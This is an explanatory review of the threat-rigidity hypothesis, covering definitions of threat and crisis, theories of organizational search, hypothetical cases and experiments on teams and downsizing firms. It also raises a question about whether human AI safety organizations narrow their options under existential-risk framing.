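# Threat-rigidity: how organizations in crisis narrow their alternatives, and whether AI safety organizations do the same

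## Threat, crisis and the search for alternatives

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which holds that a person, group or organization under threat takes in less information, leaves decisions to fewer people and falls back on what it already does well. If they were right, organizations consider the fewest options when they most need a good one. Researchers in psychology, management and political science have since looked for this pattern, or similar ones, in laboratory teams, firms and governments.

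### Threats and crises

In this literature, whether something is a threat depends on what people believe. *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity* (Amabile and Conti, 1999), a study of corporate downsizing, restates the 1981 definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance in which individuals, groups or organizations perceive impending harm to their vital interests. By this definition, managers who believe their biggest customer is about to leave are under threat even if they are wrong. If the customer is secretly about to leave, the company is in danger, but its managers are not under threat until they suspect it. The harm must also be serious, so losing a minor contract does not qualify.

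Crisis has a more specific meaning, and the political scientist Charles Hermann gave it its classic definition. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, Hermann (1969) defines a crisis for governments as a situation that threatens the decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time before events change the decision they face, and takes them by surprise. In an earlier version of the definition, from a 1963 article reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008), an event counted as a surprise only if the organization had not recognized that it might happen. Lacking a plan for it was not enough.

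The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 meets all three conditions. American officials had not expected the missiles and saw them as a grave danger. They also had little time, because once the missiles were ready to fire, any attempt to remove them might provoke a launch. President Kennedy first met his advisers about the missiles on 16 October, and a week later he proclaimed a naval blockade.

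Berlin in 1961 meets only the condition of threat. On 4 June Moscow gave the Western powers six months to pull their troops out of the city, or it would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany. The demand alarmed Washington, but it had half a year to respond and had expected it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had made a similar demand in November 1958 and had boasted for months that he would sign such a treaty. American officials argued among themselves and the Western allies split sharply over what to do.

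Hermann did not think this contrast was an accident. He expected each combination of threat, time and surprise to produce its own way of deciding. Four of his combinations involve high threat:

| Hermann's name for the situation | Time to decide | Surprise | How he expected governments to decide | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Short | Yes | A few top officials skip normal procedure and lean on past analogies, with little new information | Missiles in Cuba, 1962 |
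| Innovative | Long | Yes | Able people search at length, and ideas that had no backing before get a hearing | Britain's notice in 1947 that it would stop aiding Greece, which led to the Marshall Plan |
| Reflexive | Short | No | Officials carry out a plan they already have, with small changes | The Berlin blockade, 1948 |
| Deliberative | Long | No | Many agencies study the problem and bargain over rival proposals | The Berlin ultimatum, 1961 |

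In this scheme, Hermann expected high threat to make officials search harder than usual if they had time. He expected a small circle to decide with little information only when time was also short. The 1981 prediction attributes the narrowing mainly to threat, a difference that matters a good deal for any organization facing a grave but slow danger. The predictions in Hermann's table are hypotheses, each supported by one or two historical cases. Later work gives some support for treating the conditions separately. In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton (2014) examined 81 cases of crises that crossed borders and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they made decisions.

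Management researchers use "crisis" more loosely. In a 1998 article, Christine Pearson and Judith Clair define an organizational crisis as an improbable, high-impact event that threatens the organization's viability, has unclear causes and remedies, and seems to demand swift decisions. In their review of earlier work, crises come as a surprise only "sometimes". Bundy and colleagues (2017), in *Crises and Crisis Management*, include surprise but leave out time pressure. They define a crisis as an event that managers and stakeholders perceive as highly salient, unexpected and potentially disruptive. Two studies of "crisis" may therefore cover rather different situations, and a result from one may not apply to the other.

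### How organizations ordinarily choose

To tell whether threat changes how an organization chooses among alternatives, we need some idea of how it normally chooses. The traditional economic model assumed that a decision-maker surveys every option, works out the consequences of each and takes the best. The economist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed a less demanding model, which distinguished all the options open to a person from the smaller set the person actually considers. It also let the person simply sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of ranking them all.

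Simon's example is a man selling a house who decides that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he takes the first one that meets his price. He might have got $25,000 by waiting, but he cannot know that. Simon added that over a series of such choices, people raise their standards or consider fewer options when good options are easy to find, and lower their standards or consider more options when good ones are scarce. The more persistent they are, the more they respond to scarcity by widening the search rather than lowering their standards.

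Organizations often hardly search for alternatives, because they already have a routine. Marshall Schminke, in *Strategic Response Hierarchies as Reaction to Environmental Threat* (1994), compares this to a military base's response to an air-raid siren, which is planned in advance because stopping to design one could be fatal. He argued that firms keep similar ready-made programs for recessions, and he looked for them in employment records from 25 groups of American industries during the recession of 1973–74. On average, the industries began to cut overtime about six months after the stock market turned down in January 1973, and regular weekly hours a little later. They began to cut production workers after about twelve months and supervisors after nearly fifteen. He had predicted this order, from the cheapest and most easily reversed measure to the most painful, although the gap between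 the first two steps was too small to be statistically reliable.

Schminke also believed that the industries ran their usual program for about thirteen months, roughly the length of an ordinary recession, and then switched to a harsher one. This claim is less convincing, because he dated the switch from a bend in each employment curve and used the midpoint of the decline when he could find no bend. His data also describe industries, not individual firms. Still, the harsher measures were deeper cuts of the same types as before, which fits what Richard Cyert and James March, two theorists of the firm, had earlier called problemistic search. They observed that when a routine stops working, organizations look for a solution close to the problem and close to what worked last time.

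March (1991), *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, later gave the field its standard terms for the choice between old methods and new ones. Exploitation means using and refining what the organization already knows how to do, and exploration means experimenting with what it does not. An organization needs both, and they compete for the same money and attention. Exploitation has an advantage because its rewards come sooner, are more certain, and go to people close to the work. Practice increases this advantage, since each success with a method improves the organization's skill at it and makes the next success more likely. An organization can become so good at an inferior method that switching to a better one, at which it would be a beginner, never seems worthwhile.

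All of this can happen without a threat. An organization may stick to its favourite method because it feels threatened or just because it has experience with it, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

March illustrated the harm with a computer simulation. Fifty members of an organization hold beliefs about thirty facts, some right, some wrong and some blank, and the organization keeps an official view on each fact, which starts out blank. In every round, members may adopt the official view where it differs from their own, and the official view moves toward the majority opinion among members who have more of the facts right than it does. Eventually everyone agrees, though not necessarily on the truth. The organization ended up with the most accurate beliefs when its official view changed quickly but its members were slow to adopt it. This is because the official view can improve only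 by drawing on members who disagree with it, and when members conform quickly, few still disagree. A simulation cannot show how common this is in real organizations, but it shows how members can reach agreement before their beliefs are accurate.

The threat-rigidity hypothesis is interesting because these accounts of normal choice seem to predict the opposite. In Simon's model, a decision-maker who runs short of satisfactory options may widen the search. In the tradition that March summarizes, organizations search more when their best known option falls below their target. A failing firm is below its target almost by definition, so it should be searching widely. The two views can be partly reconciled if threatened organizations search harder but only in familiar places, as Cyert and March's work suggests. Even so, the ordinary theory does not readily explain why an organization would consider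 fewer options under threat.

### Narrowing and focus

A hypothetical charity with nine staff tests private wells for contamination in a farming county. Last year the director listed eight ways to close a modest budget gap. She asked all nine staff, the treasurer, the county health officer and the head of a similar charity in the next county for their views. She also read the accounts, a survey of well owners and two published reports on how other small charities had coped.

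This year the foundation that provides most of the charity's income announces that it will stop paying in four months. The director now lists only two options: dismiss three people, or plead with the foundation for one more year. She also consults fewer people and sources than before, talking only to the treasurer and reading only the cash forecast.

Whether she has made a mistake depends on the six options that dropped off the list. If they were all like the government grant, which takes a year to arrive, the charity would run out of money long before they could help, and leaving them out was sensible focus. But suppose the charity next door would gladly have merged, kept all nine jobs and gone on testing wells, and its head would have said so if anyone had telephoned. Then the narrowing did harm, because it removed an option better than either of those she kept.

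Chess shows how many alternatives a decision-maker can safely ignore. Simon took two positions from the middle of a game and estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. By looking only for lines that led toward a clearly winning position, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. Narrowing the search in this way is not rigidity, because a player who tried to consider every line would never get to move.

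Simon argued that people generally do not know how much effort it would take to find another option, so they cannot simply search until that effort exceeds what the option is likely to be worth. He is surely right about the director of the charity, who cannot estimate the effort of a telephone call she has not thought of making. In both versions of the story, she lists two options, consults one person and reads one document. Researchers can count such things fairly well, but, like the director, they have difficulty assessing missing options, and can much less often establish what those would have achieved. A fall in the counts is therefore evidence of narrowing, but only weak evidence of harm.

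Two illustrations in Hermann's 1963 article, in Boin's collection, show the difference between evidence of narrowing and evidence of harmful narrowing. In the first, a psychologist interviewed officials in a government department and found that they consulted fewer people about a problem as time pressure grew. The finding doesn't show whether the people they skipped had anything useful to add. In the second, an anthropologist on a small Polynesian island found himself in a position of authority when natural disasters threatened the population. He recalled that the emergencies had so absorbed him that for several days he did not think of migration, which he later regarded as the obvious long-term solution. This is much closer to evidence of harmful narrowing, since it identifies the missing option and gives some reason to think it was a good one. However, it is one man's recollection, and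 Hermann presented his cases as illustrations, not as proof.

### Existential risk and AI safety organizations

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, such as people irreversibly losing control over their future. An organization uses existential-risk framing if it describes its work as an effort to prevent such an outcome. AI safety organizations are bodies whose stated purpose includes reducing severe risks from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California is a research non-profit, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a funder, and PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. Anthropic builds such systems while giving safety as its mission, and other AI companies, including Google DeepMind, employ safety teams. Many people in these organizations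 believe that the stakes of their work could hardly be higher, though they mostly expect the danger to unfold over years rather than days. The question is whether that belief affects them as threats affected the teams, firms and governments in the research, leading them to consider fewer approaches, consult fewer outsiders and leave more to a few leaders, or whether something else better explains their behavior.

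## The threat-rigidity model

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton published their hypothesis in *Administrative Science Quarterly* as *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. The article is a review, and it contains no new data, according to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary on a website about psychological safety at work. They drew on research on individuals under stress, on cohesion and conformity in groups, and on organizations in crisis or decline to argue that people react to threat in much the same way in all three settings. The article became a standard reference. *Issue Selling and Issue Management*, a list of Dutton's publications, includes two reprints, the second in the 1999 collection *Classics in Management Thought*.

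### How threat leads to rigidity

In the model, a threat first leads to restriction of information and constriction of control. Control can narrow when decisions move to fewer people, usually higher in the hierarchy, or when formal rules replace individual judgment. Restricted information and narrower control together make the dominant response, the one practiced most, more likely.

The two changes could work together to make an organization less likely to try something new. Before it can do so, someone usually has to notice that the situation is new, and someone with authority has to act on it. Restriction of information makes people less likely to notice. Constriction of control leaves the decision to a few senior people, who often built the existing method and have the most experience with it.

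De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, points out that the 1981 article also covers threats that don't endanger survival. He suggests that a company in no danger of closing may still feel threatened when it keeps missing its own targets, although this stretches the idea of "vital interests" somewhat.

In an individual, threat produces anxiety and physical arousal, and attention narrows. *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), an anonymous outline of the article, describes how people then concentrate on the most prominent cues, miss peripheral ones and rely heavily on what they already believed, so they may ignore a warning or fail to follow directions. Drive theory, which experimental psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, holds that arousal also directly strengthens whichever response a person has learned best. This helps with practiced tasks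 and hurts with unfamiliar ones. For example, a British driver in France who meets a truck on a bend may swerve left, which is the safe direction in Britain but puts him in the truck's path in France.

Most of the evidence on individuals in the 1981 paper came from those two decades, so it was already a generation old. Stress experiments are also a limited guide to organizations, because a psychologist can make a volunteer anxious for an hour but cannot threaten the volunteer's livelihood for years.

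Pressure to agree causes much of the narrowing in groups. Members under threat draw closer together and loosen their ties with other groups, so fewer outside views reach them. If they also want a consensus, they tend to ignore solutions that differ from the favored one, play down dissenters' objections and give more say to members who already dominate. The psychologist Irving Janis had earlier called a similar pattern groupthink. This can happen even when the leader doesn't demand it. In airline cockpits, junior crew members tend to question the captain less during an emergency, and sometimes even withhold useful information.

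For an organization, the threat may be a shortage of money, a new competitor or a shrinking market. Urgent messages overload the usual channels, and managers cope by relying on what they already know and communicating in simpler terms. They centralize decisions, add formal procedures and cut costs. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton called all this a "mechanistic shift," a phrase that Amabile and Conti quote in their study of downsizing.

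A hypothetical ferry company with sixty employees runs boats between a mainland town and an island. When fuel prices jump, the captains, the bank, the suppliers and worried islanders all start calling the owner. She cannot answer everyone, so she asks for a single page each morning with the fuel bill and the ticket sales. She insists on approving every purchase herself and stops letting captains add sailings on busy days when they think it worthwhile. Then she cuts the winter timetable.

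The overload in this story depends on time as well as threat. If the same calls had come in over two years, the owner could have handled them all. This part of the model therefore fits Hermann's crises, in which officials have little time, better than a slow danger. Anxiety and pressure for agreement might still narrow the alternatives considered by an organization that had years to respond, but overload alone probably would not.

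Cost-cutting may fit the model because it can affect both control and information, though the connection is not obvious. De Schryver suggests that cuts can return control to the top by removing the budgets and positions from which other people exercise power. Cuts can also restrict information, because surveys, travel and trials of new services are often among the easiest things to cut.

### When threat unites a group and when it divides one

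Writers who cite the hypothesis often leave out half of its prediction for groups. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton expected members to unite behind their leaders if they blamed the threat on an outside source and thought they could beat it. But if members blamed their own group's failings or expected to lose, the model predicted that cohesion would fall, leaders would lose influence, members would voice dissent and control would loosen.

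Both conditions have to hold before the group unites, so an outside threat is not enough on its own. The ferry crews meet both, because they can blame the price of fuel on the world market and have seen prices fall again before. They accept the owner's cuts, and a captain who thinks the new timetable is foolish may keep quiet out of loyalty. Psych Safety points out that the pressures that silence people then come with things that feel like virtues at the time.

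Suppose instead that the company is short of money because the owner bought a secondhand boat that spends half the year under repair. The mechanics had warned her about the engine and now say so openly, and some captains want her brother to take over. The model predicts much the same unrest if the threat comes from outside but looks unbeatable.

Unrest of this kind does not necessarily make an organization flexible. Dissent brings more options into the discussion, and looser control may let someone try one of them. But people who cannot agree on a new course may continue with the old one by default. The second half of the prediction is more about how members will treat one another than about what the organization will do.

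It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the model fits both groups that unite under threat and groups that fall apart. To count either outcome as evidence, a researcher has to find out whom the members blamed and whether they expected to win, preferably before seeing how they behaved. Leaders complicate this because they have an interest in persuading everyone that the trouble came from outside.

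Researchers also disagree somewhat about what confidence does. In the 1981 model, a group that expects to beat an outside threat becomes more uniform. *Organizing For Resilience* (Sutcliffe and Vogus, 2003) argues nearly the opposite, that members who jointly believe their group can act become less defensive, notice more and so find more places where they could make a difference. Both could be right about different kinds of confidence. A crew may look for options if it trusts its own range of skills, but see no reason to if it trusts the captain's plan.

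### When the familiar response works

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued that rigidity can help or harm an organization, depending on how much its conditions have changed. In their account, a familiar response may be exactly right when change is incremental and conditions differ only a little from those the organization has already mastered. Under radical change, what the organization has learned no longer applies, and persisting with it makes the threat worse. Sutcliffe and Vogus observe that later researchers have mostly linked rigidity with bad results.

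For the ferry company, the rise in fuel prices is an incremental change. The company has been through two such rises, and both times it saved enough by cutting half-empty winter sailings until prices fell. The owner does the same within a week. She can act quickly because her one-page report contains the two figures she needs, she decides alone, and the crews go along. If she had spent three months consulting everyone, she would probably have made the same decision, and the company would have had less money left.

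Some years later, the government announces that it will open a bridge to the island in two years. The owner tells the crews that the islanders will stay loyal to the boats, and most of the crew members believe her. She brings back the one-page report, takes over purchasing and cuts the winter sailings. The ticket sales she studies every morning hold up well and give her no warning, because the islanders have no other way to cross until the bridge opens.

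One of her engineers thinks the boats could carry freight to a second island farther out. The company would have to survey the harbor there and refit a boat, and the spending freeze rules out both. When the bridge opens, hardly anyone uses the company's route, even though its timetable is very efficient.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton called the effect two-edged because it increases both an organization's potential for survival and its potential for extinction. A looser ferry company, where captains spent money as they saw fit and meetings ran long, might have run out of cash during the fuel crisis, but it would also have been more likely to hear about the second island. On this view, rigidity makes both good and bad results more extreme, and its average effect depends on how often an organization meets each kind of change.

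The model also predicts that the crews would have dissented if they had expected the bridge to ruin them, and the engineer might then have found people willing to listen. By reassuring them, the owner helped keep them from considering the one plan that could have saved their jobs.

Incremental and radical change are much easier to tell apart afterwards. To recognize the bridge as something new, the owner needed traffic forecasts, or an account of what had happened to other ferries when bridges opened, and she had stopped reading such things. An organization that narrows as soon as it feels threatened may commit itself to the familiar response before it knows which kind of change it faces. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review on emergency management, makes a similar distinction: habitual responses sometimes work, but they often fail against a large, new threat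 that nobody foresaw. The bridge suggests that a threat can also do damage when an organization has two years' notice but misjudges how much the threat will change.

Sutcliffe and Vogus dispute that organizations in crisis must narrow their alternatives. They think an organization can prepare by, for example, letting the people who know most about a problem decide what to do and building teams with broad experience. It might then stay flexible even when it has a lot to lose. This is plausible, but the support for it was indirect. Most of what they knew about resilience came from research on vulnerable children, and they acknowledged that there had been little systematic research on resilience in organizations.

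### From one mind to an organization

The boldest claim in the 1981 article is that the same process occurs in a person, a group and an organization. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton said their conclusions were more speculative than they would have liked, because the studies they combined used overlapping but not equivalent ideas of threat and control.

Constriction of control, for example, means in an organization that decisions move up the hierarchy. One person has no hierarchy, so the nearest equivalent is habit taking over from deliberate choice. Threat may well cause both, but who makes a decision is a separate matter from how a person makes it. An experiment showing that threat makes people fall back on habit therefore does little to establish that it moves decisions up an organization's hierarchy.

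Kozlowski and Klein (2000) called a theory of this type a homologous multilevel model, meaning that it relates the same variables in the same way at each level, and described threat-rigidity as the most commonly cited example. They also wrote that the model was untested, that its propositions were open to debate, and that it included only limited discussion of how individuals' characteristics combine into those of a group.

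Amabile and Conti had written a year earlier that the theory's account of organizations had "considerable empirical support." The two judgments seem to concern different claims, so they may not conflict. Amabile and Conti were referring to studies of organizations, mainly ones in crisis. Kozlowski and Klein were discussing the parallel across all three levels, and a study of organizations alone cannot show that individuals and groups behave the same way.

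How much information an organization uses depends on how its members work together as well as on what each of them notices. If the ferry company "uses less information," this could mean that each of its sixty employees notices less. To establish that, a researcher would have to measure the employees separately and check that they had changed in similar ways, because, as Kozlowski and Klein explain, an average describes a group poorly when its members differ. But the company can also lose information when every employee is as alert as ever, if the engineer's idea never reaches the owner. Conversely, sixty anxious people might each fix on a different danger and together watch as much as before.

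According to Kozlowski and Klein, individuals also generally change faster than the groups and organizations they belong to, and effects that start with individuals take longer to appear at higher levels. A person's attention can narrow in seconds, while an organization may take months to rewrite its rules or move authority to headquarters. A researcher who surveys a company a week after bad news might find anxious staff and an unchanged organization, but a second survey a year later could give a different result.

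De Schryver raises the more basic objection that people in an organization do not all react alike. He adapts a model of risk-taking to show how easily two managers can disagree. Suppose they differ mainly in their targets, with one hoping for 1,000 ferry passengers a day and the other for 800. If the boats carry 900, the first sees a failure and wants to try something new, while the second is satisfied and wants to leave things alone. The company has no single reaction until they settle their disagreement.

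In De Schryver's reading of threat-rigidity, top managers commit to the existing strategy and remove or discipline people who resist. Because this takes effort, he expects it only occasionally, especially after a sharp run of bad news makes them fear losing control. He proposes looking at who holds back information. If top managers do, the organization is responding as the theory predicts, but if middle managers do, the evidence points to individual behavior. This test is probably too strict, because overloaded channels can keep information from an organization's leaders without anyone at the top deciding to restrict it.

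Some scholars defend borrowing ideas across levels. Whetten, Felin and King (2009) argue that researchers can do this properly if they treat organizations as social actors, because doing so draws attention to what is distinctive about organizations. Fisher and Aguinis (2017), in *Using Theory Elaboration to Make Theoretical Advancements*, advise asking which parts of a theory work the same way at the new level and which parts change. One of their examples is Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti's study of the camera company Polaroid. The study used ideas about how individuals think to examine how Polaroid's top managers understood new technology and how that understanding limited what the company did.

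The Polaroid example suggests a stronger argument for threat-rigidity than the analogy between minds and organizations. The managers' beliefs affected Polaroid because the managers ran it. If threat moves decisions to fewer people, an organization depends more on how those people think, and any narrowing of their attention affects everyone else. The ferry company's owner is anxious and now decides everything, so her anxiety can shape the company's decisions even if an organization can't itself be anxious.

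If this is right, research on individuals applies to organizations through their leaders, and it should apply best where a few people already hold most of the power. It should apply less well to a large organization where many departments make decisions separately. There the model depends on group and organizational mechanisms, such as pressure for agreement and overloaded communication channels, and each of these needs its own evidence.

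To find out how far the parallel holds, researchers would have to measure individuals and their organizations together, and more than once. Chen, Bliese and Mathieu (2005), in *Conceptual framework and statistical procedures for delineating and testing multilevel theories*, found the existing tools for testing multilevel theories limited and inflexible, and proposed new ones. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the research on threat-rigidity and still called for studies that follow its effects across levels and over time. They also asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses. They found that work using the theory had often strayed from its assumptions and central arguments.

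## Tests of threat-rigidity in teams and firms

Researchers cite threat-rigidity far more often than they test it. *Threat Rigidity* (Martins, 2017), a doctoral thesis in management, describes it as one of the most cited theories in strategy. Yet Martins knew of only a very short list of papers that had tried to confirm it, and their results were mixed. Experiments on teams are the easiest to interpret because the researcher decides which teams face a threat. Studies of firms involve real jobs and money, but researchers can't control which firms face a threat.

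### Teams under physical threat

Threat-rigidity implies that when a team is under stress, junior members defer more to the leader and the leader listens less to them. Some experiments before 1981 suggested otherwise. In 1955 the psychologist J. T. Lanzetta found that members of four-person groups under stress asked for one another's opinions more and competed less for leadership. E. P. Torrance later observed that members of military teams did defer more to their leaders under stress, but that the leaders also sought more advice.

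Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the two predictions against each other with 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student sat alone and met his teammate over closed-circuit television, but the teammate was an actor on videotape. Some students met Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others met Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. The student then looked at 25 pairs of checkerboard patterns and chose the one in each pair that he thought had more white. After seeing his teammate's choice, which usually differed from his own, he made a final decision. The patterns were so evenly matched that there was no right answer.

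Driskell and Salas told the students in the stress condition that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room while they worked, though none was released. These students knew tear gas from their training and strongly disliked it, and the room had warning signs and exhaust vents to make the threat convincing. The students were also told that only their own final answers would count toward the team's score.

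Students who outranked their partner kept their own answer in 73 percent of disagreements in calm conditions and 60 percent under stress. For students whose partner outranked them, the figure fell from 57 percent to 41 percent. Both groups listened more under stress, by about the same amount. Threat-rigidity predicts that juniors will listen more under stress and seniors less, so only the juniors fit the prediction.

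This is good evidence against the idea that frightened leaders always stop listening, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of fear from the effect of added responsibility. The stressed students had extra responsibility as well as the prospect of tear gas, and Driskell and Salas suggest that people may take advice partly to share the blame for a mistake. The experiment also measured only whether people accepted advice, since every student made his final decision alone and nobody gave orders. Driskell and Salas add that the leader of a pair has only one person to consult, whereas the head of a large organization could listen more to a few trusted subordinates and ignore everyone else.

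Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, objected to simple tasks like this one because teammates do not need each other to complete them. Kamphuis thought management simulations produced realistic teamwork but gave the experimenter little control, and built a computer-based task meant to offer both. The work cites Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly's 1985 study, which used a management simulation called Tycoon, as an example of restriction of information, and a 1989 study by Linda Argote, Marlene Turner and Mark Fichman as an example of constriction of control, both predicted effects.

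Teams of three civilians had to plan the evacuation of a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, another logistics, and the third led the team. Each had information the others lacked, and messages kept arriving about snipers, snow, broken vehicles and the family back home. Thirteen teams worked under normal conditions. Another thirteen sat in a climate chamber, believing that the oxygen might fall to the level at an altitude of 6,000 meters, though the air never changed. A physician had warned them about headaches, heart palpitations, vomiting and fainting.

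The table gives each difference between the two sets of teams in standard deviations, a measure called *d*. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large.

| Measure | Source | Under threat | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening relevant messages that were easy to miss | Computer log | Less | 0.72 |
| Sense of having an overview | Questionnaire | Weaker | 1.03 |
| Control by the leader | Questionnaire | More | 1.17 |
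| Leader involving others in decisions | Questionnaire | Less | 0.76 |
| Deliberation among members | Content of emails | Less | 1.05 |
| Passing information to the right person | Computer log | Less | 0.90 |
| Forwarding messages a teammate had missed | Computer log | Less | 0.71 |
| Errors in the evacuation plan | Count of errors | More | 2.06 |

The first two rows concern restriction of information and the next three concern constriction of control, so Kamphuis found both effects in the same teams. The figures are imprecise because there were only 26 teams. The three smallest effects are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The true effect on the opening of messages could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 1.5. The difference in errors is too large to dismiss as chance, but the experiment doesn't show that narrowing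 caused the errors. Worried people may plan badly even without narrowing, and a leader may take over because the team is already falling behind.

The two experiments disagree about leaders, perhaps because advice took more effort to get in one than in the other. The Navy students were shown their partner's answer automatically, while Kamphuis's leaders had to draw information out of two busy specialists. Leaders under threat may accept advice that reaches them without effort but stop asking for advice that doesn't, though neither experiment tested this. The kind of threat probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because tear gas and thin air both caused what Driskell and Salas call ambient stress, which continues however well people do the task, rather than stress that ends if they succeed.

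Kamphuis also found that training could prevent some of the damage. In a second experiment, 174 officer cadets at the Netherlands Defence Academy worked on the same kind of evacuation in 58 teams. Some teams first learned each member's job and discussed how to combine what they knew. Threat made members of untrained teams less aware of who knew what, less coordinated and less likely to monitor one another's work, but it did not have these effects in trained teams. The reported results do not include how much control leaders took, so the training may have protected teamwork without making leaders any less controlling.

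The tear gas and thin air lasted for one laboratory session, and no decision by the team could remove them. A firm losing customers faces a longer threat, which it can often reduce.

### Creativity during job cuts

Amabile and Conti studied downsizing at a company that sold electronics around the world and had more than 30,000 employees. They had surveyed its staff in January 1993 for an earlier project. About four months later, the chairman announced that disappointing profits and a radical shift in the company's main market would force it to cut its workforce by 12 to 15 percent. Amabile and Conti therefore had a measurement from before the announcement, which is rare in research on organizations.

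They surveyed new samples of employees in July 1994, when the cuts were about 60 percent complete; in December 1994, as the cuts ended; and in May 1995. In all, 754 people took part, 455 of them in the first survey. Employees described their workplace on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Average score | January 1993 | July 1994 | December 1994 | May 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of the work | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
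| Productivity | 2.91 | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.87 |
| Freedom in one's own work | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Organization's encouragement of new ideas | 2.58 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
| Obstacles such as risk avoidance and internal politics | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 2.18 |

Creativity fell by more than half a standard deviation and was still well below its starting level five months after the cuts ended. Productivity had nearly recovered by then, so a manager who tracked only output might have thought the harm was over.

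Amabile and Conti used two scales that come fairly close to the two predicted effects, though they did not measure either effect directly. If the company had centralized control, employees should have felt less free in their work. They did feel less free, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the loss had disappeared by May 1995. If information had stopped flowing, employees should have reported less encouragement of new ideas, because that scale covers how actively ideas move around the company. Measured in standard deviations, encouragement fell about twice as far as freedom, and it recovered more slowly. This hints that information flow was restricted more than control was centralized, but the evidence is weak because the encouragement scale also covers things like rewards and recognition.

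The company's records provide a check that does not depend on employees' opinions. Between the year the cuts began and the year they ended, the number of employees fell by 15 percent, while invention disclosures, in which employees report new inventions to the company, fell by 24 percent, or roughly a tenth per employee. Patent applications fell by only 12 percent, but they take a long time to prepare and probably reflected earlier work. Amabile and Conti could get figures for only these two years, so they could not tell whether disclosures were already declining before the cuts.

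Employees who expected more cuts in their own department reported less creative work, as did those whose teams had broken up. Past cuts in the department mattered less. This fits the hypothesis fairly well, because a threat is harm that people expect, and a finished layoff no longer threatens those who remain. But together the three measures accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in creativity scores after the cuts began. The same people also reported both their expectations and their creativity, so a gloomy employee might have answered both sets of questions negatively.

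The people who answered the later surveys may also have differed from those who answered the first. The company offered incentives to leave voluntarily before it laid people off, and inventive engineers might have found new jobs most easily. If so, average creativity could have fallen without any individual becoming less creative.

Two threats are also hard to separate here. The shifting market threatened the company, and cutting costs is part of the response that threat-rigidity predicts. The cuts then threatened the employees. Amabile and Conti's results mostly concern the effects on employees, and show much less about whether the executives who ordered the cuts had considered fewer alternatives than usual.

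### How threatened managers judge new ideas

In *Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival*, Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues (2023) examined the possibility that employees keep having new ideas during a crisis but their managers no longer want them. They distinguished incremental creativity, which makes small changes to what already exists, from radical creativity, which breaks with current practice. A salesperson who picks a different brand of clothes for the mannequins is being incrementally creative, while moving the whole business from shops to the internet is radical. They expected threatened managers to reward incremental creativity and penalize radical creativity, since small changes resemble what the organization already does well.

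Their first study took place in a North American technology company whose new flagship product was failing. Before the chief executive publicly admitted how poor sales were, 186 employees rated themselves on each kind of creativity. About two months later, after the admission, managers rated every employee's performance as low, medium or high. Two months after that, the company dismissed about a third of its staff.

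Employees who described themselves as more incrementally creative received better ratings, and those who described themselves as more radically creative received worse ones. Both effects were modest, with standardized coefficients of 0.23 and −0.22. Employees with better ratings were much more likely to keep their jobs. Halinski and colleagues concluded that radical creativity indirectly reduced an employee's chance of keeping their job during the cuts.

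In the same data, however, the simple correlation between radical creativity and keeping one's job was −0.01, so employees who described themselves as radically creative lost their jobs about as often as anyone else. The indirect effect appears only when the analysis traces the path through performance ratings and controls for other factors, including incremental creativity. Many people reported both kinds of creativity, so the two effects may have largely cancelled each other out.

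The study also lacked a comparison company that wasn't under threat, and some managers dislike radical ideas even in good times. Halinski and colleagues therefore ran two online experiments with people who supervised employees in their real jobs. Participants imagined that they were managers at a fast-growing technology company and rated a fictional employee from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, with 410 participants, the company's new flagship product had either succeeded or failed. In the second, with 565, a competitor's product had either succeeded or failed.

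When the company's own product succeeded, managers gave almost the same rating to an employee who kept proposing radical ideas (4.19) as to one who followed procedure (4.17). When the product failed, they rated the radical employee 3.31 and the conventional one 3.64. Threat therefore created a gap of about a third of a point. In the second experiment, the radical employee already scored 0.10 lower without threat, and threat widened the gap to 0.21.

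These effects are small. In the first experiment, the product's failure lowered the conventional employee's rating by about half a point, and the radical employee's by about a third of a point more. Managers in a failing company may become harsher toward everyone, and only a little more so toward people with radical ideas.

The predicted reward for incremental creativity did not appear in either experiment. In a later analysis, Halinski and colleagues found borderline signs of it, which they had not predicted, among managers with little preference for creativity. The penalty for radical creativity is a more reliable finding because it appeared in all three studies.

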